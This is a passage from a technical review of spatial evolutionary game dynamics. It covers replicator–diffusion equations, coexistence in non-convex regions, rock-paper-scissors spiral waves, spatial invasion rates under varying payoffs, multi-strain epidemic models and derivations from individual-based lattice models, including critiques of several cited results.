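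The game may also change the total population. In *A Finite Population Destroys a Traveling Wave in Spatial Replicator Dynamics*, Griffin, Mummah and deForest (2020) simulated rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 0.2 for a win and −1 for a loss. When the population density was even and selection could not change it, the three strategies followed one another around a ring at a speed of about 0.27. When payoffs also determined births and deaths, the population collapsed and became uneven. The regular wave disappeared, and each strategy's share at each place fluctuated more and more widely.

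The title is broader than the result. The wave occurs in a cyclic game, not a contest between two ESSs, and only when the average payoff is negative, which also makes the population die out. *Spatial Dynamics of Higher Order Rock-Paper-Scissors and Generalisations* (Griffin, Feng and Wu, 2023) later added contests among three individuals and found similar waves in populations that do not decline, with even or uneven density, so a finite population alone is not enough to destroy a wave.

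### The shape of the region

A front on an infinite line can keep moving forever. In a bounded region, it either reaches the edge, and one strategy takes over, or stops, and each strategy keeps a territory. If the two strategies have equal diffusion rates and the density is even, the shape of the region determines whether this coexistence can last.

On an interval with no-flux boundaries, every patterned state is unstable. Small disturbances φ of a stationary pattern P grow at a rate equal to the largest possible value of

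[∫ g′(P) φ² dx − d ∫ (φ′)² dx] / ∫ φ² dx.

Differentiating the stationary equation shows that φ = P′ makes this zero. But the function that gives the largest value must have zero slope at both ends of the interval, and P′ does not. The largest value is therefore positive, so some disturbance grows. If α = β, a border in the middle of a long interval is still unstable, though it may take an extremely long time to move.

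R. G. Casten and C. J. Holland proved in 1978, and Hiroshi Matano in 1979, that the same is true in every convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Patches of both strategies therefore cannot persist in a disc or a rectangle, whatever the payoffs. One strategy takes over, or in exceptional cases the population stays at an unstable state.

Matano also showed that stable patches can exist in regions that are not convex. The standard example is a dumbbell, in which a narrow corridor joins two wide chambers. If everyone uses strategy 1 in one chamber and strategy 2 in the other, too few individuals pass through the corridor to change the majority on either side.

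The corridor can stop even the risk-dominant strategy. The strategy's front may travel along the corridor, but it then has to spread into the second chamber from a small opening, like the edge of a small cluster. With α = 3, β = 2 and d = 1, a round cluster needs a radius of about 3.2 units to grow, so a front that emerges from a much narrower corridor stops at the opening.

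## Can space keep strategies alive that would die out in a mixed population?

A dumbbell-shaped region can keep two strategies alive when only one of them would survive in a well-mixed population. Survival here is a weaker condition than stability, because the numbers may rise and fall forever as long as no strategy dies out.

A model is persistent if, from every start that includes all strategies, each strategy's share eventually stays above some positive level, which may depend on the start. It is permanent if the same level works for every start. Hofbauer and Schreiber (2022), in *Permanence via invasion graphs*, equate coexistence with permanence because permanence means that species recover even from large disturbances. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors, in which the population circles the equal mix, is persistent but not permanent, because a strategy that starts near extinction keeps returning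 to near extinction.

A strategy can survive in a region while being absent from parts of it. Bratus and colleagues therefore apply the definition to each strategy's total over the region.

### What diffusion cannot do

Diffusion has no effect on a disturbance that is the same everywhere, so a uniform state that is unstable in a well-mixed population is unstable in every region, at every diffusion rate. A population that starts uniform also follows the well-mixed game exactly, as Griffin and colleagues note for rock-paper-scissors. Taken literally, the definitions therefore mean that space can't make an unstable uniform state stable or a non-permanent game permanent, because they include uniform starts. Space can keep strategies alive only from uneven starts, through patterns or waves.

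In the simplest case, space cannot keep the weaker strategy alive. If strategy 1 earns more than strategy 2 against both strategies, and the shares diffuse at a common rate, Freire and colleagues prove that strategy 1 takes over everywhere as long as it is present somewhere at the start. Movement soon gives it at least a small share at every place, and the result then follows from the comparison principle. The proof also allows the diffusion rate to vary from place to place and a current to carry everyone along.

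### Rock-paper-scissors and spiral waves

No strategy dominates in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win has a payoff of 1 + a, a loss −1 and a tie 0, with a greater than −1. In a well-mixed population, small disturbances of the equal mix oscillate, and their size grows at the rate −a/6. The population returns to the equal mix if a is positive and circles around it if a is zero. If a is negative, the swings widen until each strategy in turn makes up almost the whole population while the other two come close to extinction.

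A rare strategy can invade each pure population in all three cases, so invasion alone does not determine whether the strategies coexist. Hofbauer and Schreiber give this game as an example where the sizes of the growth rates matter as well as their signs. Among rock players, rare paper players increase at rate 1 + a and rare scissors players decline at rate 1. The game is permanent if paper increases faster than scissors declines, which again means that a is positive.

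Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, simulated a cyclic contest between three species whose numbers swing more and more widely when the population is well mixed. Each site of a square lattice holds one individual of species A, B or C, or is empty. A kills neighbouring B, B kills C and C kills A. Each killing leaves an empty site that a neighbour's offspring can fill. Individuals also swap places with neighbours or move to empty sites. The mobility M is roughly the fraction of the lattice that one individual explores per unit of time.

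At low mobility, all three species survived in rotating spiral waves, in which each species chases the one it kills. Above a critical mobility of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, two species died out, and each species was equally likely to survive. Reichenbach and colleagues located this threshold by simulating lattices of 400 to 40,000 sites, each for a time proportional to its number of sites. With increasing lattice size, the probability that two species had died out by the end of the simulation approached 0 below the threshold and 1 above it.

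The size of the spirals explains the threshold. Quadrupling the diffusion rate doubles the length of every pattern, so the wavelength is proportional to √M. It was about 0.21 of the lattice's width at M = 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.65 at M = 3 × 10⁻⁴. At about 0.8, the spirals no longer fit and the population behaves as if it were well mixed. Scaling from 0.65 to 0.8 puts the critical mobility at M ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, which agrees with the simulations. Changing how fast individuals killed and reproduced changed the critical mobility but not the critical wavelength.

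For bacteria on a 10 cm Petri dish with ten generations a day, the threshold is about 500 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* swimming in very soft agar can exceed 1,000, and firmer agar slows them, so an experiment could test above and below the threshold. Reichenbach and colleagues also cite experiments in which three competing strains of *E. coli* coexisted only when they interacted locally, as on a dish.

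Reichenbach and colleagues found that differential equations without chance events produce spirals of the same wavelength. These equations extend a model that May and Leonard proposed in 1975, in which killing leaves empty space. They are not replicator equations, and Griffin and colleagues show that results for such models do not automatically carry over to the replicator equation. Mobility remains central to work on May–Leonard-type models, as in the review *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) and in *Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2025).

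### Waves on a ring

For the replicator equation itself, most of the evidence comes from travelling waves on a ring. Pairwise rock-paper-scissors has such waves only if a is negative. Griffin and colleagues studied a version with contests among three individuals. Beating two opponents at once adds 2α to an individual's payoff, losing to two at once subtracts 2β, and further terms keep the population's average payoff at zero. The equal mix is unstable in a well-mixed population if β exceeds α, which is also the condition for travelling waves.

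They explain the waves by saying that diffusion stabilises the unstable equal mix. Their own formula does not support this. On a ring of length 2π, a disturbance with k waves around the ring grows at the rate

(β − α)/3 − dk²,

and for a uniform disturbance k is zero. In their main example, α = 1, β = 1.5 and d = 0.1. A single wave grows at the rate 0.067, but a uniform disturbance grows at 0.167.

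The uniform disturbance did not appear in the simulation because each strategy began with the same smooth wave, shifted by a third of the ring from one strategy to the next. The equations preserve this symmetry, so every strategy's total stays at exactly one third. When Griffin and colleagues started from less symmetrical profiles, with totals of 0.40, 0.17 and 0.43, no travelling wave formed. The whole ring began to oscillate in step, and the swings widened towards extinction everywhere. Uneven population density only delayed this.

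A small travelling wave cannot prevent such an outcome. As d approaches 1/6 in the example, the wave shrinks towards the uniform state, and a uniform disturbance still grows almost as fast as in a well-mixed population. Larger waves might resist the disturbance, but simulations from symmetrical starts cannot show whether they do. The lattice spirals are better evidence that space can keep strategies alive, because they formed from random starts.

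### Longer cycles

Visomirski and Griffin (2026) studied cycles of n strategies in which each beats one neighbour in the cycle, loses to the other and ties with all the others. The payoffs for winning and losing are again 1 + a and −1, and all strategies diffuse at the same rate.

A short calculation explains much of what they found. Consider a disturbance in which each strategy lags behind the previous one by j/n of a full oscillation. In a spatial mode with decay factor λ, it grows at the rate

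(a/n) cos(2πj/n) − λd.

A disturbance oscillates unless its lag is exactly half a cycle. With three strategies, the cosine is −1/2 for every lag, so oscillations grow only if *a* is negative. With four, the oscillating disturbances have a lag of a quarter cycle and a cosine of zero, so selection does not amplify them and diffusion damps any wave. With five or more, the cosine is positive for some oscillating disturbances and negative for others, so waves are possible for either sign of *a*.

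| Strategies | Well mixed, a negative | On a ring, a negative | On a ring, a positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | swings widen towards extinction | travelling wave | uniform equal mix |
| 4 | two survive | "frozen wave" | uniform equal mix |
| 5 | two survive | travelling wave | travelling wave |
| 6 | two or three survive | travelling or frozen wave, depending on the start | travelling wave |

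When a is positive, all the strategies survive even in a well-mixed population, so the waves in the last column aren't needed to preserve them. When a is negative, the waves preserve strategies that would otherwise die out, but the travelling waves again came from symmetrical initial conditions. In the six-strategy wave, opposite members of the cycle ended up with identical profiles, so the game worked like ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

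The frozen waves are patterns that don't move. With four strategies, 1 and 3 share some stretches of the ring, and 2 and 4 share the others. The partners protect each other because any invader that beats one of them loses to the other, and when a is negative, a loss lowers the invader's payoff more than a win raises it. For a = −1/2, a pair resists invasion as long as neither partner makes up more than two thirds of it.

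If the two strategies in each alliance are equally common, the game is a coordination game between the alliances. Let p be the combined share of strategies 1 and 3. They each earn a(1 − p)/2, and strategies 2 and 4 each earn ap/2. Because a is negative, each alliance does better where it is common. The two are equally strong, so the border between them doesn't move.

Such a pattern is unstable on a ring, as in any coordination game with equal diffusion rates and even density, but its borders may move extremely slowly. For a = −1/2 and d = 0.01 on a ring of length 2π, a small shift in the borders between two equal territories takes several hundred thousand time units to double. Visomirski and Griffin ran their simulations for 400 time units from random starts. Frozen waves formed in 25 to 34 of 64 runs with four strategies, and in 20 to 28 of 64 with six, depending on a and d. The remaining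 runs seemed to keep oscillating without a regular wave.

Similar patches appeared in one two-dimensional simulation with six strategies. But curved borders move much faster. At d = 0.01, a round patch of radius 1 would shrink to nothing in about 50 time units.

### Global regulation of the second kind

Bratus and colleagues tried to improve the strategies' chances by changing the model of movement. Under their global regulation of the second kind, strategy i grows at the rate (Au)_i − f(t) + d_i Δu_i per individual, where f(t) keeps the total over the region constant. In a stationary state with every strategy present everywhere, the regional totals form an interior equilibrium of the well-mixed game. If that equilibrium is unique, a pattern can only add waves to it. Each wave, with amplitudes c, has to satisfy

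(Ac)_i = λ_k d_i c_i for every strategy i.

If all diffusion rates equal d, this means that λ_k d is an eigenvalue of A, a number μ for which Ac = μc has a non-zero solution. Patterns of this kind are then impossible if λ_1 d exceeds the largest real eigenvalue. Bratus and colleagues state the same condition for unequal rates, with the smallest rate d_min in place of d. Their proof treats the equations for different strategies as if they shared one rate, and the result can fail when some payoffs are negative:

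| | against 1 | against 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| payoff to 1 | 2 | −1.5 |
| payoff to 2 | 1.4 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are about 0.89 and 0.11. With λ_1 d_1 = 1 and λ_1 d_2 = 1.1, both rates satisfy the condition. Yet the unit interval has the stationary patterns

u_1 = 5/11 + 3h cos(πx), u_2 = 6/11 + 2h cos(πx),

for any h up to 5/33.

A correct condition uses the symmetric part of A, which is the average of A and its transpose. Multiplying the equation for a wave by c_i and adding over all strategies gives

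c·Ac = λ_k Σ d_i c_i² ≥ λ_1 d_min |c|².

The left-hand side is at most s|c|², where s is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part. So if λ_1 d_min exceeds s, which is about 2 in the example, no pattern can have every strategy present everywhere. The original condition is still correct when no payoff is negative, as in most models of molecules that help each other replicate.

### Six types of RNA

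Bratus and colleagues applied the equation to a network of six types of RNA, based on a laboratory experiment in which all six survived. Types 1, 2 and 3 form a ring in which each helps the next replicate, at a rate of 1.75. Types 4, 5 and 6 each promote their own replication, at a rate of 0.7. Each member of one group also helps one member of the other, at a rate of 2. In a well-mixed population, the state with all six types is unstable, and in numerical experiments three types died out.

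The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is about 3.29, so patterns with all six types present everywhere can exist on the unit interval only if at least one diffusion rate is below 0.33. With rates of 0.4 and 0.5, the population became uniform and three types died out. With rates of 0.04 and 0.05, all six survived, and their totals seemed to oscillate indefinitely. Under the earlier form of global regulation, three types died out even at the lower rates.

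The system is not permanent at the lower rates by Bratus and colleagues' own definitions, though they describe it as permanent, because a population that starts out uniform still follows the well-mixed equation and can lose three types. Their simulations show survival from one set of uneven starting profiles. They also chose the replication rates, so the match with the laboratory result is only suggestive.

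### Why rare types benefit

A simpler game from their 2016 work makes it easier to see how types survive under this regulation. Strategy 1 earns 1.1 against itself and 1 against strategy 2, while strategy 2 earns 1 against strategy 1 and 0 against itself. Strategy 2 therefore does worse against both and dies out in a well-mixed population, but it survived in a simulation with d_1 = 1.1/π² and d_2 = 0.5/π².

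With this d_1, strategy 1 alone can have the stationary profile 1 + h cos(πx), for which f = 1.1. When h = 1/2, users of strategy 1 at the crowded left end earn 1.65, but the movement term lowers their growth by 0.55, so their net growth is zero. A few users of strategy 2 at the same place earn only 1.5, but the movement term hardly affects them, so they grow at the rate 0.4.

The difference arises because the movement term is proportional to a strategy's own density. If a strategy becomes ten times rarer but its profile keeps the same shape, its loss per individual at a peak is also ten times smaller. Under ordinary diffusion, the loss per individual depends only on the shape. The equation therefore favours rare strategies wherever density is uneven, and strategy 2 survives because of this assumption about movement, not because of space in general. Density must also be uneven enough. If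 h were below 0.1, strategy 2 would decline everywhere when rare.

In this simulation, the population also withdrew from part of the region. Bratus and colleagues call such profiles solutions with bounded support. For a ring of n molecules in which each helps the next at the rate a, and all diffuse at the same rate d < a/π², one stationary state is

u_i = [1 + cos(πx/l)]/(nl) for x < l, and 0 beyond, with l = π√(d/a).

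With a = 1 and d = 0.025, the molecules occupy just under half of the interval. They don't spread into the rest because every term in the equation, including the movement term, contains the factor u_i, so a type can never enter a place where it is absent. Ordinary diffusion would immediately bring in a few individuals.

Bratus and colleagues also state a theorem for unequal diffusion rates, but the profiles in its proof are stationary only if all the densities that vary reach zero at the same point. Elsewhere in the proof, some types keep a constant density beyond that point even though their net growth there is not zero.

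A second theorem shows that a system can be permanent even if the well-mixed game fails a standard test for permanence, provided the occupied part of the region is small enough. The theorem assumes that at least one type's profile always remains uneven by some fixed amount. The simulations suggest that this unevenness can persist, but the theorem does not show which starting profiles lead to it.

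## What changes when payoffs differ from place to place?

In all the models so far, the payoff matrix is the same everywhere. Real habitats vary, and a risky fight may be worthwhile only where nest sites are scarce. If the payoffs a_ij(x) depend on position, each place has its own game, with its own Nash equilibria and ESSs.

For two strategies, only two differences between payoffs matter in the equal-rate model:

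r_1(x) = a_12(x) − a_22(x) and r_2(x) = a_21(x) − a_11(x).

The first is the growth rate of strategy 1 at x when it is rare among users of strategy 2, and the second is the growth rate of strategy 2 when it is rare among users of strategy 1. The share p of strategy 1 then follows

∂p/∂t = p(1 − p)[r_1(x)(1 − p) − r_2(x)p] + d Δp.

Where both rates are positive, the local game has the ESS p̂(x) = r_1/(r_1 + r_2). But a population with this mix everywhere is usually not stationary, because selection has no effect at p̂(x) and diffusion changes the mix wherever Δp̂ is not zero. With a no-flux boundary, the population is stationary only if p̂ is the same everywhere, for example when r_1 and r_2 vary with position but their ratio does not.

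Suppose patches A and B exchange migrants. Patch A has the running example, whose ESS is one third strategy 1. Patch B has the same game with the strategies' roles swapped, so its ESS is two thirds strategy 1. If migration changes strategy 1's share in each patch at a rate of 0.1 times the difference between the two shares, the shares settle at about 43% in A and 57% in B. Neither patch is then at a Nash equilibrium of its own game. In patch A, strategy 1's payoff stays about 0.06 below strategy 2's, but migrants from B replace the share it loses.

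### The spatial invasion rate

A rare strategy 1 grows in some places and declines in others. While it is rare, its share follows the linearised equation

∂p/∂t = r_1(x)p + d Δp.

Its profile soon approaches a fixed shape ψ(x), positive everywhere, which grows or shrinks at a single rate ρ_1:

d Δψ + r_1(x)ψ = ρ_1ψ.

Mathematicians call ρ_1 the principal eigenvalue of this equation. It is the spatial invasion rate of strategy 1, which can invade when rare if ρ_1 is positive. The corresponding rate for strategy 2 is ρ_2. Without a current, ρ_1 is the largest value, over all functions φ on the region, of

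[∫ r_1 φ² dx − d ∫ |∇φ|² dx] / ∫ φ² dx.

As for rare newcomers in a patterned population, this rate lies between the plain average of the local rates and the highest of them.

A second two-patch example shows what happens in between. Suppose strategy 1 grows at the rate 0.3 when rare in one patch and declines at the rate 0.5 in the other. If m is the migration rate,

ρ_1 = −0.1 − m + √(0.16 + m²).

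| Migration rate m | Invasion rate ρ_1 |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.06 |
| very large | −0.10 |

At m = 0.3, strategy 1 is three times as common in the good patch as in the bad one. If the patches are equally populated, three quarters of its users grow at 0.3 and one quarter decline at 0.5, for an average growth rate of 0.1. As migration slows, users build up in the good patch, and ρ_1 rises from near the plain average of the local rates toward the best local rate.

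In *Asymptotic behavior of the principal eigenvalue and basic reproduction ratio*, Zhang and Zhao (2021) trace both limits to an epidemic model with symmetric migration between patches. With asymmetric migration, the fast limit is a weighted average. In *Asymptotic behavior of the principal eigenvalue*, Peng, Zhang and Zhou (2018) give the plain average as the fast limit for continuous space with no-flux boundaries.

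The decline of ρ_1 with movement is very general. Altenberg (2011) proved in *Resolvent Positive Linear Operators Exhibit the Reduction Phenomenon* that if movement itself causes no losses, speeding up all movement by the same factor never raises the growth rate of a rare type. This holds for both patches and diffusion. Altenberg's result grew out of Samuel Karlin's work on how subdividing a population preserves genetic variation. The result also implies that a gene that reduces dispersal has an advantage when growth rates differ between places.

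Raising diffusion while a current stays the same can have the opposite effect, as *Evolution of dispersal in advective patchy environments* (2022) points out for patches. A theorem by Chen and Lou, which Peng and colleagues restate, helps explain this. On an interval with a steady one-way current, the invasion rate approaches the local rate at the upstream end as diffusion becomes very slow, even if conditions are better elsewhere. More diffusion can then help a strategy that does badly upstream.

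### What the signs of the invasion rates determine

Freire and colleagues studied the two-strategy equation with payoffs, diffusion and a current that may all vary from place to place. With constant payoffs, the signs of r_1 and r_2 determine which of the four classical regimes applies, but when payoffs vary, the signs of ρ_1 and ρ_2 only partly classify the spatial outcomes.

| Signs of the invasion rates | Constant payoffs | Payoffs that vary |
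| --- | --- | --- |
| both positive | one stable mix | both strategies persist, possibly in several stable patterns |
| one positive, one negative | the strategy that can invade takes over | that strategy persists, but the other may persist too |
| both negative | both pure populations are stable | both pure populations are stable, and stable mixed patterns may also exist |

A positive invasion rate guarantees that a strategy's share eventually stays above some positive level at every place, but the final state can still depend on the starting shares. In one simulation, on an interval of length 1 with d = 0.01, r_1 was −0.16 + 0.32x and r_2 was −0.2 + 0.4x. Both strategies could invade, at rates of about 0.06 and 0.08. However, a population that started with 10% of strategy 1 settled into a different mix from one that started with 90%, because the game is a coordination game in the left half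 of the interval.

Fronts explain the last row of the table. In another simulation, r_1 = −1.5 + x and r_2 = −0.5 − x, again with d = 0.01. The game is a coordination game everywhere, and both invasion rates are about −0.72. Strategy 2 is risk-dominant in the left half and strategy 1 in the right half. A border in the middle is stable because, if it moves into either half, the risk-dominant strategy there pushes it back. With constant payoffs, no such border on an interval is stable.

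### A stable mix that includes a strategy unable to invade

The second row is the most surprising case. Strategy 2 can invade and strategy 1 cannot, yet Freire and colleagues show that strategy 1 can survive in a spatially distributed population if it starts out common enough. This requires at least one of r_1 and r_2 to change sign within the region.

Their main example has

r_1 = −0.3, r_2 = 0.5 − 2x and d = 0.01

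on the unit interval. The invasion rates are ρ_1 = −0.3 and ρ_2 ≈ 0.15. From a uniform start with 20% of strategy 1, the strategy died out. From a start with 50%, the population settled into a patterned state with both strategies.

Near the left end, strategy 2 earns more whatever the opponent does. Beyond x = 0.25 the game becomes a coordination game, and beyond x = 0.4 strategy 1 is risk-dominant. Strategy 1 can therefore persist in the right-hand part of the interval once it is common there, although it declines everywhere when rare. Strategy 2 can always survive on the left. The transition between the two strategies is gradual at this diffusion rate because a front would be almost as wide as the interval.

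Freire and colleagues find when such states arise by multiplying a nonnegative function r_1(x) by a number a and varying a. When a is negative, strategy 1 cannot invade. At a = 0, a branch of mixed stationary states meets the state without strategy 1. The branch initially extends towards negative a in a backward bifurcation and towards positive a in a forward one, so in the forward case small mixed states appear only when strategy 1 can invade.

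If s measures the small share of strategy 1 along the branch, its initial direction is

da/ds = ∫ r_2 ψ²ψ* dx / ∫ r_1 ψψ* dx.

Here ψ is the profile of rare users of strategy 1 at a = 0, and ψ* is the weight that each place has in determining long-term growth. The bifurcation is backward if the numerator is negative. At a = 0, rare users of strategy 1 neither gain nor lose from selection, so with no-flux boundaries ψ is constant. Without a current, ψ* is constant too. The condition then reduces to

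∫ r_2(x) dx < 0.

This simpler form follows directly from adding up selection over the region. When s and a are small, strategy 1 is spread almost evenly, so its total change is approximately

s [a ∫ r_1 dx − s ∫ r_2 dx].

A stationary state requires the bracket to be zero. If the average of r_2 is negative, a must be negative as well.

The states close to a = 0 on a backward branch are unstable and mark the threshold share below which strategy 1 dies out. In the example, r_1 = 1 before it is multiplied by a, and the average of r_2 is −0.5, so the threshold at a = −0.005 is about 1%.

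A negative average is therefore not enough for a stable mix. An ordinary coordination game has a backward branch too, and all its mixes are unstable. But suppose that strategy 2 can also invade when rare, so that

average of r_2 < 0 < ρ_2.

When *a* is slightly below zero, the threshold state and the pure population of strategy 1 are both unstable, and the comparison principle guarantees a stable mix between them. This requires strategy 2 to do badly on average but well enough in one area to increase when rare.

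### The effect of faster movement and currents

Faster diffusion weakens strategy 2's refuge. In the example, ρ_2 falls to zero when d reaches about 0.03. At d = 0.04, Freire and colleagues found no stable mix, and either strategy could take over, depending on the starting conditions.

Currents of different speeds can have opposite effects. With r_1 = 1 before scaling, r_2 = 0.1 − 2x² and d = 0.01, no stable mix was found at negative a without a current. A rightward current of speed 0.05 produced one through a backward bifurcation. At a speed of 0.1, the bifurcation was forward.

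The weighted average of r_2 explains this sequence, once one corrects the boundary condition for ψ*. The paper gives ψ* zero slope at the ends, which would make it constant here, so the current could not change the direction of the branch. Integration by parts instead requires dψ*′ = −cψ* at the ends for a current of speed c to the right, and this gives

ψ* = e^(−cx/d).

Upstream places, where strategy 2 does best, therefore get more weight in the average. The weighted average of r_2 is −0.57 without a current, −0.04 at speed 0.05 and +0.06 at speed 0.1. The bifurcation changes from backward to forward at a speed of about 0.06. Without a current, the average and ρ_2 are both negative, which is why no stable mix appeared. At speed 0.05, the average is still negative but ρ_2 is positive.

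### What resistance to rare mutants still means

Maynard Smith and Price defined evolutionary stability by whether a mutant can spread when it is rare. In the example with r_1 = −0.3, strategy 2 passes this test at every place, and a population that uses only strategy 2 returns to that state after any small disturbance. But the same region has another stable state in which strategy 1 persists. A strategy that cannot invade when rare may therefore survive once it is established. The order in which strategies arrive, and where they first become common, can permanently determine the outcome.

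The patterned state may also be open to a third strategy. Shift the payoffs at each place so that strategies 1 and 2 each earn 0 against themselves. The residents' mean payoff is then

Q(x) = (r_1 + r_2)p(1 − p),

and a third strategy has to earn more than Q to grow at x. In a stable mix of two strategies in a well-mixed population, r_1 + r_2 is positive, and so is Q. Freire and colleagues found stable patterned states in which the average of Q over the region is negative.

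A newcomer that neither gains nor loses when rare in a population of either resident alone can sometimes invade when both are present. In a well-mixed population at the stable mix, it would decline at the rate Q. In a patterned state with a negative average Q, however, its average growth rate is positive, so its spatial invasion rate is positive too.

For a stationary state without a current, on a region of volume 1, dividing the equation by p and integrating shows how this can happen:

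average of Q = d ∫ |∇p|²/p² dx + ∫ r_1(1 − p) dx.

The first term is never negative, so the average can be negative only if r_1 is negative somewhere. Stability against changes in the residents' own shares is therefore a separate property from resistance to a new strategy, and a definition of evolutionary stability for distributed populations would need to specify which one is required.

### An epidemic with many strains

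The equation assumes equal movement and treats shares as if they diffused directly. *Derivation of a spatial replicator system with environmental heterogeneity* (Madec and Gjini, 2025) derives a version for patches from a model of infectious disease, where these assumptions arise naturally. Hosts are uninfected, infected once or infected twice, possibly by different strains, and become susceptible again after recovery. Transmission, recovery and susceptibility to a second infection may differ between patches.

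The derivation requires the strains to be almost alike and migration to be slow. Let ε be a small number that measures both the differences between strains and the migration rate. If ε is zero, each patch quickly reaches constant totals of uninfected, singly infected and doubly infected hosts, and any mix of strains can persist because the strains are identical. When ε is small but positive, the totals still settle quickly, but the mix of strains changes on a time scale 1/ε times as long.

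On that slow scale, the share z_i of strain i in a patch follows

dz_i/dτ = Θ z_i [(Λz)_i − z·Λz] + d Σ_k w_k (z_i^(k) − z_i),

where z_i^(k) is its share in patch k. The payoff matrix Λ and the speed of selection Θ belong to the patch. An entry λ_ij of Λ, multiplied by Θ, is the growth rate of strain i when rare in a patch where everyone infected has strain j. Payoffs thus come from measurable properties of the strains rather than from a game that the modeller chooses.

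The weights w_k depend on host movement and on how common infection is in each patch. Suppose hosts move equally often each way between two patches, and a first infection does not affect susceptibility to a second. Recovery and host turnover together remove infections at the rate 0.5. With transmission rates of 1 and 2, half the hosts are infected in the first patch and three quarters in the second. The formula then multiplies the effect of migration on the first patch by 1.61 and on the second by 0.60. The more heavily infected patch therefore has more influence on the other's mix, as a crowded site does when players migrate.

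In continuous space, this asymmetry becomes a current in the equation for the shares. Le and Madec (2023) found this for slowly diffusing hosts in *Spatiotemporal Evolution of Coinfection Dynamics*. If hosts diffuse fast, their model reduces to a single non-spatial system with averaged parameters. In *Multi-strain SIS dynamics with coinfection under host population structure*, Madec, Cinardi and Gjini (2026) also obtain one replicator equation for a structured host population, with invasion rates that depend on the structure.

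Freire and colleagues used the continuous version to look for their coexistence mechanism in an epidemic. They let transmission and the clearance of double infections vary in space, and obtained invasion rates of about −0.0041 for strain 1 and 0.00053 for strain 2. Strain 1 still persisted when its initial share was 90%. This is suggestive, but the population may not have settled by time 1,000, when the final profile is shown, because a rare strain 2 would grow only about 1.7-fold by then. The paper also describes the local invasion rate of strain 1 as positive everywhere, which is incompatible with the invasion rate of −0.0041.

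The derivation requires that the disease can persist in every patch without migration, because the strains' shares are undefined in a patch where infection disappears. It also requires all hosts to move at the same rate, whatever their infection. A strain that made its hosts move less would bring back the problem of unequal diffusion rates.

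## Do the equations still describe populations of separate individuals?

A reaction–diffusion equation treats a population as a continuous density, so a millionth of a Hawk can occupy a place and reproduce. Real populations consist of separate individuals who meet a limited number of neighbours and whose births, deaths and moves involve chance. Mathematicians have derived equations from models of such individuals in several ways, and the payoffs in the resulting equations sometimes differ from those in the original game.

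### Four descriptions of one game

Durrett and Levin (1994), in *The importance of being discrete (and spatial)*, compared four kinds of model. The individual-based one is a grid of sites that can each hold any number of Hawks and Doves. Its rules, given in Durrett's *Stochastic Spatial Models* (1999), are that individuals hop to neighbouring sites, die faster when their site is crowded, and multiply at a rate equal to their average payoff in the surrounding 5 × 5 square of sites.

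The patch model also has separate individuals, but they play everyone in their own patch, and migrants are equally likely to go to any other patch. The well-mixed model is an ordinary differential equation for total numbers, and the reaction–diffusion model adds diffusion to it. The four models agree for some games and disagree for others:

| Model | One stable mix | Two stable pure strategies | Hawks always earn more but die out alone |
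| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well mixed | both strategies persist | the start decides | both die out |
| Patches | both persist | the start decides | both persist |
| Reaction–diffusion | both persist | one strategy wins wherever it starts in sufficient numbers | both die out |
| Individuals on a grid | both persist | one strategy wins | both persist |

For a game with two stable strategies, the outcome depends on whether the model includes distances. Without them there can be no front, so neither strategy can advance into the other's territory. The entries in the last column depend on whether the model treats individuals as separate.

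The payoffs in that last game are −0.6 for a Hawk against a Hawk, 0.9 for a Hawk against a Dove, −0.9 for a Dove against a Hawk and 0.7 for a Dove against a Dove. In the differential equations, Hawks become an ever larger share of the population until everyone dies out. On the grid, a few Doves end up with no Hawks nearby and start new colonies. Surviving Hawks eventually reach these colonies, and the cycle repeats. Durrett's simulations show large swings in population size on a grid of 50 × 50 sites and smaller ones on 150 × 150, because population sizes in distant parts of the larger grid do not rise and fall together. Durrett conjectured that both strategies persist at least when migration is fast, but had no proof.

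### When individuals move fast

Individuals that move many times between births and deaths keep mixing locally. De Masi, Ferrari and Lebowitz (1986) proved a theorem, restated in Durrett's survey, that if neighbours on a grid exchange places at a rate proportional to 1/spacing², local frequencies come to follow a reaction–diffusion equation as the spacing between sites shrinks. The equation's reaction term is the average effect of births and deaths when the states of neighbouring sites are independent.

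This average can differ from the reaction term of the well-mixed equation. Durrett and Levin showed that the correct limit of an individual-based model may behave differently from the well-mixed equation with diffusion added. Their Hawk-Dove rules illustrate why. An individual's 5 × 5 square includes the individual itself, which matters when few others are around. With fast migration, the number of others in the square follows a Poisson distribution. If its mean is μ, an individual makes up on average a fraction

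(1 − e^(−μ))/μ

of those counted in its square.

For μ = 1 this fraction is 63%. If Hawks and Doves are equally common, the average payoffs are then about −0.32 for Hawks and 0.41 for Doves, compared with 0.15 and −0.10 in the well-mixed equation. Doves therefore multiply in a sparse population if deaths from crowding are rare enough, and once Doves are common, Hawks can multiply too. A continuous equation can describe this recovery, but only if its reaction term comes from the rules for individuals.

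### Weak selection and shared ancestors

An equation can hold even if individuals do not move. In *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations*, Cox, Durrett and Perkins (2011) proved a limit theorem for populations with small differences between strategies. In *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, Durrett (2014) applied the theorem to games.

Suppose every site of a cubic lattice holds one individual that plays the game with its six neighbours. Its fitness is 1 + wP, where P is its average payoff and w is small. Under the birth–death rule, individuals reproduce at a rate equal to their fitness, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour of its parent. Under the death–birth rule, individuals die at rate 1, and the neighbours of the empty site compete to fill it, with chances proportional to their fitness.

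Now let w tend to zero, while the spacing between sites shrinks as √w and time speeds up by the factor 1/w. The local shares then follow

∂p_i/∂t = (1/6) Δp_i + s p_i [(Bp)_i − p·Bp],

where s is a constant and B is a modified payoff matrix. This is the equal-rate equation that Hadeler studied. Density stays even because each site always holds one individual, and diffusion comes from parents placing offspring next door. All strategies do this in the same way, so the theorem does not justify equations with unequal diffusion rates.

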